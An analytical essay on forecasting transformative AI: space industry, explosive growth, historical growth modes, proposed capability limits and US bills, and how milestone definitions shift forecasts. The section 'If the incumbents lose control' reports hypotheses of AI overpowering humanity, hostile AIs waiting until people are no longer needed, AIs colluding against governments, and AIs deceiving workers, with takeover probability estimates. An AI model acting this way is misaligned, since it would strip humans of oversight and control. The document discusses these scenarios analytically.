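Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors to object to them. In 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to test its AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. According to Google, a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground. The company thought launch prices might fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching and running a data center in space could cost roughly as much as the energy for one on Earth.

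To use made-up numbers, suppose that panels, radiators and chips together weigh 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of power. A one-gigawatt data center would weigh 10,000 metric tons and need 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tons. Launching it would cost $2 billion at $200 a kilogram and $15 billion at $1,500.

Putting computers in orbit gets around zoning boards and grid operators, but companies would still depend on other incumbents. Rockets take off from a country's territory or from a ship under its flag, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. The chips would still come from factories on Earth, so orbital computing would help a company that has chips but can't get a site or enough power, not one that can't get chips.

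Industry that could multiply in space, using materials from asteroids or planets, would be much harder to control. Its most ambitious form is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, taking Mercury apart to build one would take 31 years, with 99% of the material arriving in the last 4.

Some people who study space governance conclude that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leaders by expanding into space first. On one set of assumptions, the collectors multiply about 80-fold in four years, so if the first country spent $500 million to begin, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

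Others doubt that the leaders would wait. Anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, so the leading economies would already be racing one another. If industry doubled every month, a one-year head start would mean a 4,096-fold lead, and no government that understood this would give it up. A latecomer might disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining, but even a proponent of the idea thinks this has only about a 20% chance of working, and that it wouldn't work for long. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and developing it would take a research program larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

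The outcome depends largely on what the leaders do with their own land. If a leader's industry is a thousand times larger than a latecomer's but has already filled all the land that voters will allow, a latecomer that doubles its industry in space every year catches up in ten years. It never catches up if the leader also expands into space and doubles just as fast. Strict local control on Earth could therefore allow a latecomer to catch up, unless the same governments also control who can leave Earth.

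### Where the milestone has to happen

In the two-region example, output grows by more than 30% a year somewhere in the world from the first year, but world output does not grow that fast until the seventh. Output in a typical city never grows that fast while the settled region keeps its rules. If the region drops them after 40 years, the city reaches that rate some time later. Three forecasters who agree about every event could therefore say that growth above 30% arrives in 1, 7 or more than 40 years, depending on whether they mean growth somewhere, worldwide or in a typical city.

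Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its highest previous level. Growth in a single region could be enough to meet this definition while most people's lives changed little.

Industry in space would make the difference larger. If energy use on Earth grew 2% a year for 30 years, it would rise from about 18 terawatts to 33. If industry in space used another 18,000 terawatts by then, total human energy use would have risen more than a thousandfold, while energy use on Earth would have less than doubled. People on Earth might get better medicines and cheaper computing, but they wouldn't see power plants covering the landscape. A forecaster who gives a date for this milestone should say whether energy used in space counts.

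### If the incumbents lose control

Vetoes matter only while people can enforce them. In a comment on the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo gave his best guess at the order of four events:

1. AI could do 99% of remote work.
2. AI could overpower humanity.
3. AI could do 99% of all work.
4. AI is in fact doing 99% of all work.

Kokotajlo expected the first three in the same year, possibly in the same month, and the last one later. The ability to overpower people comes early because it requires an AI that can act independently and do difficult original research, but probably not the sophisticated robots needed for physical work. If AI used this ability, zoning boards and licensing laws would stop mattering, and the time to the last milestone would depend mainly on how long construction took. He also thought that AIs with hostile aims might wait until they no longer needed people. In that case, incumbents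 could seem to be in charge for a while after losing the power to refuse.

There are good reasons to think incumbents would keep their veto. An AI that could overpower its owners might still do what they wanted, and governments could use such an AI to inspect data centers and enforce their laws. They could also use other AI systems against one that rebelled. And until robots can do physical work, AI will need people to repair its power supply and make its chips. If Lee is right that AI will need tens of millions of these workers for decades, they would have a great deal of bargaining power.

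Each of these reasons is open to doubt. Developers can't yet be sure that a very capable AI will do what they want. Different AI systems might cooperate with one another against the governments that use them. An AI that needs workers could pay or deceive them. Control could also shift to national governments, which might use obedient AI to overrule their cities and professions and build wherever they liked.

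Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan reports that a worked example from the AI Futures Project gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as an irreversible loss of human control, during a full-speed takeoff. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

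These differences can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose work takes 20 years to go from automatable to automated if incumbents keep control, and 3 years if they lose it. Two forecasters could agree completely about robots, factories and adoption but disagree about how likely incumbents are to lose control. The one who thinks the chance is 25% should give a median of 20 years, and the one who thinks it is 75% should give a median of 3.

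### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies are also incumbents with something to lose, and in late 2026 two of them publicly discussed how to slow down. On November 23, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

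A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so under their proposal the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence could last indefinitely. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

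Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan's main worry about perplexity is that it measures a model only after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems, and a limit on perplexity would encourage them to do more of that. The measure would also be easy to game.

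Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly double the time between two levels of ability, so two years would become about four. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those companies, and under a limit they would have more reason to look for other improvements. A limit on perplexity would also cover gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would not. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains, as a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out.

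Governments could make limits binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep vetoes like California's.

| Bill | Main difference |
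|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The bills would affect different intervals. A rule that covers only the release of models would lengthen the interval between automated research and automated work. It would delay the models' use in the wider economy, but companies could still use unreleased models for their own research. The SAFE AI Act could slow research itself, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the AI Futures Project expects the whole period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI to last. The White House has moved faster in one respect, giving leading developers until December 31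 to hire outside safety auditors.

A single country can slow down only so much before a rival overtakes it. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan then asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late.

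In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Safety research must therefore halve the danger 5.8 times. Even if a company used all its computing power for this, each halving would take 2.9 months:

Shortest time to meet the ceiling = 5.8 × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months

The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan fitted the assumed value to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

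Gan's proposed policy starts with a year of only safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers would get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Slowing down without useful safety research could be worse than not slowing down, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer.

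Rules that cause the same total delay can impose it at different times. Gan's policy imposes the whole one-year delay immediately after the Automated Coder, and the later milestones keep their original spacing. A ceiling that slows a company only when the danger gets too high imposes the delay near the end, because at full speed the company wouldn't exceed the ceiling until the fourteenth month. An AI that would have arrived in the sixth month would arrive a year late under Gan's policy and on time under the ceiling.

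## How far apart earlier transformations were

The world economy has started growing much faster at least twice, after people took up farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters use these changes to estimate when another might come and how quickly it would unfold. They disagree about whether the growth rate jumped between a few steady levels or rose all along, and the two accounts imply very different intervals between transformations.

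### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has nearly always been steady, apart from a few rare jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted this idea to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so the estimates mainly reflect how many people there were. His preferred fit has three periods of steady growth, or modes:

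| Mode | Output doubles every | Began to dominate | Doublings it added | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 144 times |

(The 152 compares foraging with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size every 34 million years.)

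The date for industry looks late because industry takes over very gradually in this fit. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he explained as the middle of a long transition toward doubling every 6.3 years.

Multiplying a mode's doublings by its doubling time gives roughly how long it lasted. Foraging lasted about two million years and farming about 6,900. To estimate the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors:

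6.3 years / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

The starting date of the next mode is much less certain. If industry adds only as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry adds 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part of the economy gives 2067 or 2075.

Hanson also expects the transition to be quick. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that the move to farming took a few millennia and the move to industry a few centuries, each less time than the old economy took to double. If the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. If energy use kept pace with output, much faster growth and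 a thousandfold rise in energy use could be less than five years apart.

Transitions get shorter as new sectors grow faster. A new sector that starts with 1% of output has to double between six and seven times to overtake the rest. That takes about 6,000 years if it doubles every 909 years, but three months if it doubles every two weeks.

The forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on treating industry as a single mode. Hanson also tried using two modes since 1700, one doubling every 58 years and the next every 15. This fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it makes the last two jumps in growth rate only about 15-fold and 4-fold, so the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling is no faster than the "slow takeoff" that Christiano described.

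Hanson tested both fits by using only the data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted a 35-fold rise over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right. But the transition was already well under way in 1900, so the test is weak evidence of whether anyone could have predicted it from the farming era.

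Growth since then has been slower than his preferred fit predicts. When two modes contribute equally, the growth rate is halfway between theirs, so output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020. But output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Hanson's data include an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. The same allowance would shorten the 19 years to about 16, still slower than the fit predicts.

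The foraging figures are even less reliable. Hanson took one of his two early population estimates, half a million people, from a 1984 paper. Roodman found that multiplying the area and population density in that paper gives nearly ten million.

### One accelerating curve

Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, without distinct modes. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people come up with more ideas, which everybody can use, and that better technology then feeds more people. By Ord's summary, Kremer found that over the past million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. On that pattern, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

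David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for decay, it is:

Growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. This is the growth law from the discussion of AI research, with a power of 1.55.

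The curve goes to infinity, and Roodman's median date for this is 2047. He doesn't believe in the infinity, but the dates on the way to it show what the curve implies for intervals:

| Output compared with 2019 | Date on the curve | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2039 | 20 years |
| 100 times | late 2044 | under 6 years |
| 1,000 times | mid-2046 | 19 months |

If growth comes in distinct modes, as Hanson proposes, it could look ordinary until a year or two before the transformation. On Roodman's curve, growth should rise visibly for decades first. Steady growth today is therefore evidence against Roodman's curve but hardly any evidence against Hanson's modes.

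The curve fits the distant past surprisingly well. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) writes that on the right scale the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". But when he fitted the curve only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict 1820, actual output was higher than in about 95% of his simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions based on earlier data. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a sharper break from the past than the curve would predict.

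Growth since about 1960 has been too slow to fit the curve. To stay on it, output would have to double between 2019 and 2028, about twice as fast as it did in the previous 19 years. The date at which the curve reaches infinity has also moved later as data has been added. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman got a median date of 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data pushed it back 16 years, to 2047.

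Earlier predictions were no more accurate. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating growth from between 1300 and 1950 gives infinite output in the late 20th century.

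In Hanson's own comparison, his modes fit better than a simple accelerating curve. The best such curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The modes fit better partly because his fits have eight adjustable numbers, while the curve has three.

The best defense of the accelerating curve is that we know roughly why growth stopped following it. Richer people began having fewer children, so a larger economy no longer led to a faster-growing supply of inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this explains why growth stopped accelerating in the mid-20th century, and that AI workers could restore the feedback because an economy can use its output to build more of them. If so, the last sixty years are a poor guide to growth after AI can do most work. The 2047 date is no better, because it was projected as if the feedback had never stopped.

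### Lists of turning points

Other writers skip the economic data and list the great events of history. Ray Kurzweil did this in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with a series that runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, as described by Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The forecaster Theodore Modis has made several such lists. The dates given by Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, produce these gaps, among others:

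| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | *Homo sapiens* and spoken language | 400,000 years |
| First cities and agriculture | The wheel and writing | 4,620 years |
| Renaissance and printing press | Industrial Revolution | 287 years |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics, electricity and cars | 103 years |
| Modern physics, electricity and cars | Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 years |
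| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | Internet and genome sequencing | 46 years |
| Internet and genome sequencing | AI, big data and social media | 28 years |

Across the 14 events, each gap is on average 2.2 times shorter than the one before. If that continued, the remaining gaps would total only 23 years, and infinitely many turning points would have happened by about 2046. Modis instead thinks the shrinking is ending, and expects just one more turning point by about 2050. The same list therefore supports either a singularity or a slowdown, depending on the curve fitted to it.

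A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled his own list, in which the gaps between events halve each time and vanish around 2040. But in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he asks whether this is "just a by-product" of how people allocate memory to the past. A history book with one chapter on the last 50 years, one on the 100 years before that and one on the 200 before that will make history seem to speed up, whatever the actual pace of change.

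A historian writing in 1525, for example, might have listed the Black Death, the printing press, Columbus's voyage and the Reformation, with gaps of about 103, 42 and 25 years. These gaps are almost the same as the recent ones in Modis's list, which groups most of the period from the Black Death to the Reformation into a single entry.

Finding the same pattern in many people's lists, which is the usual reply, doesn't help much, because people alive today all look back from the same date. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 128 events and emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions, but the lists weren't very independent. Modis co-wrote one and edited another that came from ChatGPT, and four other contributors saw the combined list before each suggested an event or two.

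Modis's method also makes shrinking gaps likely. He grouped the events into periods that get longer further back in time, then used the clusters as his turning points. Even events scattered at random would tend to form clusters that are further apart in the distant past. He then assumed that all the turning points were equally important and calculated the complexity each one added by dividing this importance by the time to the next, so a shorter gap means a bigger increase in complexity by definition.

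Comparing lists written in different centuries would be a better test. If history is speeding up toward some date, the lists should all point to roughly that date. If memory creates the pattern, each list should point to a date shortly after it was written.

The singularity prediction has already done badly on a weaker test. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis compared an exponential trend with one that levels off, and preferred the second. In a later update, he reported that the exponential trend had predicted major turning points in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none of them. His preferred trend put the next turning point around 2033, though he has since counted AI as one, dated to 2023.

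Economic data support the long-run acceleration but cast doubt on its most recent part. Output once took hundreds of thousands of years to double and now takes about two decades, a change that faulty memory can't explain. But IEEE Spectrum reports that growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003 and that no single technology affected it much. Modis's list places the transistor and the internet in or near that period, with the gaps between milestones still shrinking. The recent part of the pattern matters most for a forecast, but it is also the part most likely to result from how people make lists.

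### Two transitions with several dates

That leaves two large jumps in output, farming and industry, whose dates depend on the definition. The first farmers settled about 10,000 years ago, but farming didn't become dominant in Hanson's preferred fit until 4856 BC. Industry could date from 1730, when growth first sped up in his four-mode fit, from 1903, when the mode with a 15-year doubling time became dominant, or from 2020. If AI began to dominate growth in 2040, the gap between industry and AI would be 310, 137 or 20 years.

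Two cases are enough to show that growth doesn't have to stay steady. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that even people who distrust every model of long-run growth should give some probability to another jump, because growth has sped up so much before. The two cases also give some support to the idea that a transition takes less time than the old economy took to double, which today would mean less than about twenty years, but we can't tell from them whether it would take two years or fifteen.

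Neither transition automated the people who come up with new ideas, so history has no example of the interval that begins when AI research no longer needs people. More inventors had to be born, fed and taught, which took a generation, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips. This could make the next transition much faster than the last two. But machines have been taking over human work for centuries, and world growth has stayed fairly steady since 1950, even as computers and the internet arrived.

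## How the choice of milestone changes a forecast

AI research has never run without people, so forecasts of what would happen if it did depend mostly on judgment. Forecasters usually give that judgment as a date for one event, and a small change in how they define the event can move the date by decades.

### The 2023 exchange

Oliver Habryka, the host, opened the debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil by asking when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. The debaters then spent three hours writing to each other about why their answers differed so much.

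Kokotajlo's median forecast for the remote-work milestone was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. The uncertainty around these medians is large. Erdil, for example, saw a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

The forecasters answered the energy question by sketching curves and did not state medians. But a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's curves put the thousandfold rise in energy use only about four years after the automation of remote work, and Kokotajlo agreed. Energy use would then have to double about every five months, starting as soon as AI could do remote jobs. Binder estimates that with today's technology the first doubling alone would take 4.3 years, so Kokotajlo's interval is possible only if AI finds much faster ways of building things almost immediately.

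Erdil distrusted arguments with such wild conclusions because he could imagine an equally compelling story for the opposite conclusion. Kokotajlo replied that how wild a conclusion sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true. They then turned from energy to remote work. Readers disagreed about energy just as much. One put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 20 years below 0.1%, while another found large-scale fusion or a Dyson swarm plausible within five years of AGI.

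The three also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo would add about 3 years to a forecast, because he thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps but not when they extrapolate a trend. Erdil preferred to multiply the forecast by some factor. The choice can greatly affect the predicted interval between milestones. If a forecaster expects one milestone in 4 years and another in 8, adding 3 years to both leaves the interval at 4 years, but doubling both extends it to 8.

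### Would the meanings of AGI come apart?

Erdil expected the term "AGI" to become less meaningful, because AI would meet some definitions long before others. He imagined systems that could pass for a person in casual conversation but couldn't do an ordinary job. Cotra disliked the term too, but she expected AI to meet every plausible definition within a few years, including those that require picking up unfamiliar skills as flexibly as people do.

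Cotra and Erdil disagree about the intervals between milestones. If Cotra is right, someone who forecasts AGI without defining it will be off by a few years at most, whereas if Erdil is right, two people using different definitions could correctly say that AGI arrived in 2026 and in 2050.

The meanings of "AGI" have already diverged to some extent. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord mentions a recent *Nature* article's argument that the best AI systems already counted as AGI. Soon afterward, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for a stricter definition of AGI.

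Cotra had also expected AI assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could handle programming tasks that take people an hour, but the programming came first. None of this refutes her view, because if AI met the easiest definitions only recently, the few years she allowed for it to meet the harder ones have barely begun.

### How their forecasts have changed

| Forecaster | Median in 2023 for replacing 99% of remote jobs | Later forecast |
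|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2030, for top-expert-dominating AI |
| Cotra | about 2036 | substantially earlier, with no exact date |
| Erdil | about 2063 | about 2055, then about 2045, for the full automation of remote work |

The range has shrunk from 36 years to about 15, mostly because Erdil shortened his forecast. He had expected a leading AI company to be earning about $30 billion a year in ten years, but a commenter pointed out that on current trends it would take about three. Erdil then cut his median from 40 years to 30. He cut it no further because AI had improved no faster than he expected at acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks. A few months later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years and remarked that most people in the world would consider even this quite aggressive.

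Cotra said her views had moved to roughly halfway between her 2023 position and Kokotajlo's. On remote work, that would mean roughly 7 years instead of 13. She had funded a set of difficult tests for AI agents and had expected AI to take two or three years to master them, but a year to 18 months looked more likely.

Kokotajlo seems to have moved in the other direction, but his two figures aren't strictly comparable, because matching the best experts at nearly everything is harder than replacing most remote workers.

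Comparisons between forecasts often depend on the choice of milestone. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how the medians of 15 forecasters and organizations have changed since 2023. Its title refers to all cognitive labor, but its chart covers most cognitive labor, and automating the last few tasks may take up a large part of the time until all of it is automated. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 gave an earlier date than Lifland for the Automated Coder but a later date for top-expert-dominating AI, so which of them has "shorter timelines" depends on the milestone.

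### Every task and every occupation

The strangest example comes from the survey of AI researchers that gave median dates of 2047 and 2116. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation:

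| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |

The median forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years. The two medians ought to be about the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

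Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the time needed for adoption. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap can reflect adoption only if many researchers ignored that instruction.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automatable, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last. Considering particular jobs may have reminded the researchers of obstacles. They may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.

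The last explanation, that researchers were thinking mainly of physical work, looks weak. If they had been, they would presumably have named more manual jobs as likely to be among the last automated. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the researchers gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a certain year. For every task, the median forecast was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second.

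Even the forecast order of the milestones was unreliable. The surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, ten years later, after 27. But researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. In Google DeepMind's tests, meanwhile, a robot failed at most of its attempts to screw in a light bulb.

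### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. An AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote to the results describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

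The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates leave out the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including those cases would move the experts' median to about 2057.

The experts' AGI forecasts are hard to reconcile with their answers about AI's impact in the same survey. The forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, yet on average the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. Either many of them think AI could transform the world before it meets this definition of AGI, or they didn't compare their answers.

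Panels have also underestimated near-term progress. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey, in which the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

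Such surprises can make the interval look longer. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before the median date for AGI. If AI managed them in 2027 and the experts didn't change their AGI date, the gap would grow to 23 years. Experts should probably revise both dates, but the size of the revisions depends on what the two milestones have in common.

Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. They note that Metaculus uses a lower bar for AGI than many other sources do. The lower bar explains some of the 17-year gap between the Metaculus date and the expert panel's, but the two groups also consist of different people.

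### Why subtracting the medians doesn't work

So far, the only way to get an interval from most of these forecasts has been to subtract one median from another. This can give a badly wrong answer even if the forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | AI research automated | Most work automated | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
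| B | 2033 | 2050 | 17 years |
| C | 2045 | 2047 | 2 years |
| Median | 2033 | 2047 | 2 years |

The median dates for the two milestones are 14 years apart, but the median interval between them is only 2 years, and none of the three cases has a 14-year interval. The 2033 median comes from case B and the 2047 median from case C, so subtracting one from the other compares dates from two different futures.

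The difference between the median dates can also understate the median interval. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios, in which AI research is automated in 2028 and most work in 2041, or in 2039 and 2040, or in 2045 and 2060. The median dates are 2039 and 2041, which are 2 years apart, but the intervals are 13, 1 and 15 years, with a median of 13.

Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average dates are 6.7 years apart, which is also the average interval. But a few extreme cases can dominate an average, and it is undefined if the milestone might never happen. An average date would be of very little use for a forecast like Erdil's, in which a fifth of the probability is more than 175 years away.

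Surveys should therefore ask for the interval directly, and separately for different starting dates. One question might be, "If AI research is automated in 2029, how many years will pass before most work is automated?" The forecaster in the table would answer 1 year for 2029, 17 for 2033 and 2 for 2045. Real forecasters would also have reasons to vary their answers. Early automation of research might mean that AI is easy to improve, which would shorten the interval, or that AI has mastered research while still being bad at other work, which would lengthen it.

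### What people say when asked for the interval

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave dramatically faster technological progress a 20% chance after two years and an 80% chance after thirty. For AI vastly better than people, the chances were 10% and 60%. Drawing a straight line between each pair of points gives a 50% chance of dramatically faster progress after about 16 years and of vastly better AI after about 24.

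These answers have hardly changed since 2016, although the median date for the starting milestone moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Researchers apparently changed their minds about when such AI would arrive but not about what would follow. Many of them may also have chosen round numbers without thinking hard about the interval.

Metaculus users expect much faster progress. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked them how long after the first weakly general AI the first superintelligent one would arrive. The median answer was 42 months in late 2024, 30 months by mid-2025 and 33 months that October. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett (2020) asked a similar question about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. The median answer was 22 months.

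Metaculus users forecast shorter intervals than the surveyed researchers, even though the Metaculus questions start from a weaker kind of AI, which one might expect to lengthen the intervals. This suggests that the two groups really disagree, though they may also interpret "superintelligent" and "vastly better" differently.

The Metaculus medians are very uncertain. In mid-2025, Metaculus users put a 25% chance on an interval of less than about 8 months and a 25% chance on more than 10 years, including a 12% chance on more than 50 years. The question also covers every possible arrival date for weak AGI, so it can't show whether users expect a shorter interval if weak AGI comes early.

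### Definitions matter more as the event gets closer

Cotra's remark that changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast applies to people who expect powerful AI within a few years. If a stricter definition always added three years, someone who expects the easier milestone in 40 years would expect the stricter one in 43, which is less than 10% longer. Someone who expects the easier milestone in 2 years would expect the stricter one in 5, which is two and a half times as long.

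Cotra's own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence also vary with the milestone. She put adequacy in AI research about two years away and supremacy about five, though a headline writer could call either one "automated AI research."

A change in the pace of progress can make the effect larger. In the 2023 debate, Cotra thought companies could increase their spending on training runs very quickly for three or four more years. After that, growth would slow because the world would have to build more chip factories and data centers. Suppose, hypothetically, that effective compute grows tenfold a year for three years and tenfold every two years afterward. A milestone that needs a thousandfold increase arrives after three years. One that needs a hundred times more compute arrives after seven, because the additional growth happens during the slower period. Habryka suggested that, for this reason, forecasts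 would tend to cluster either before or after the slowdown.

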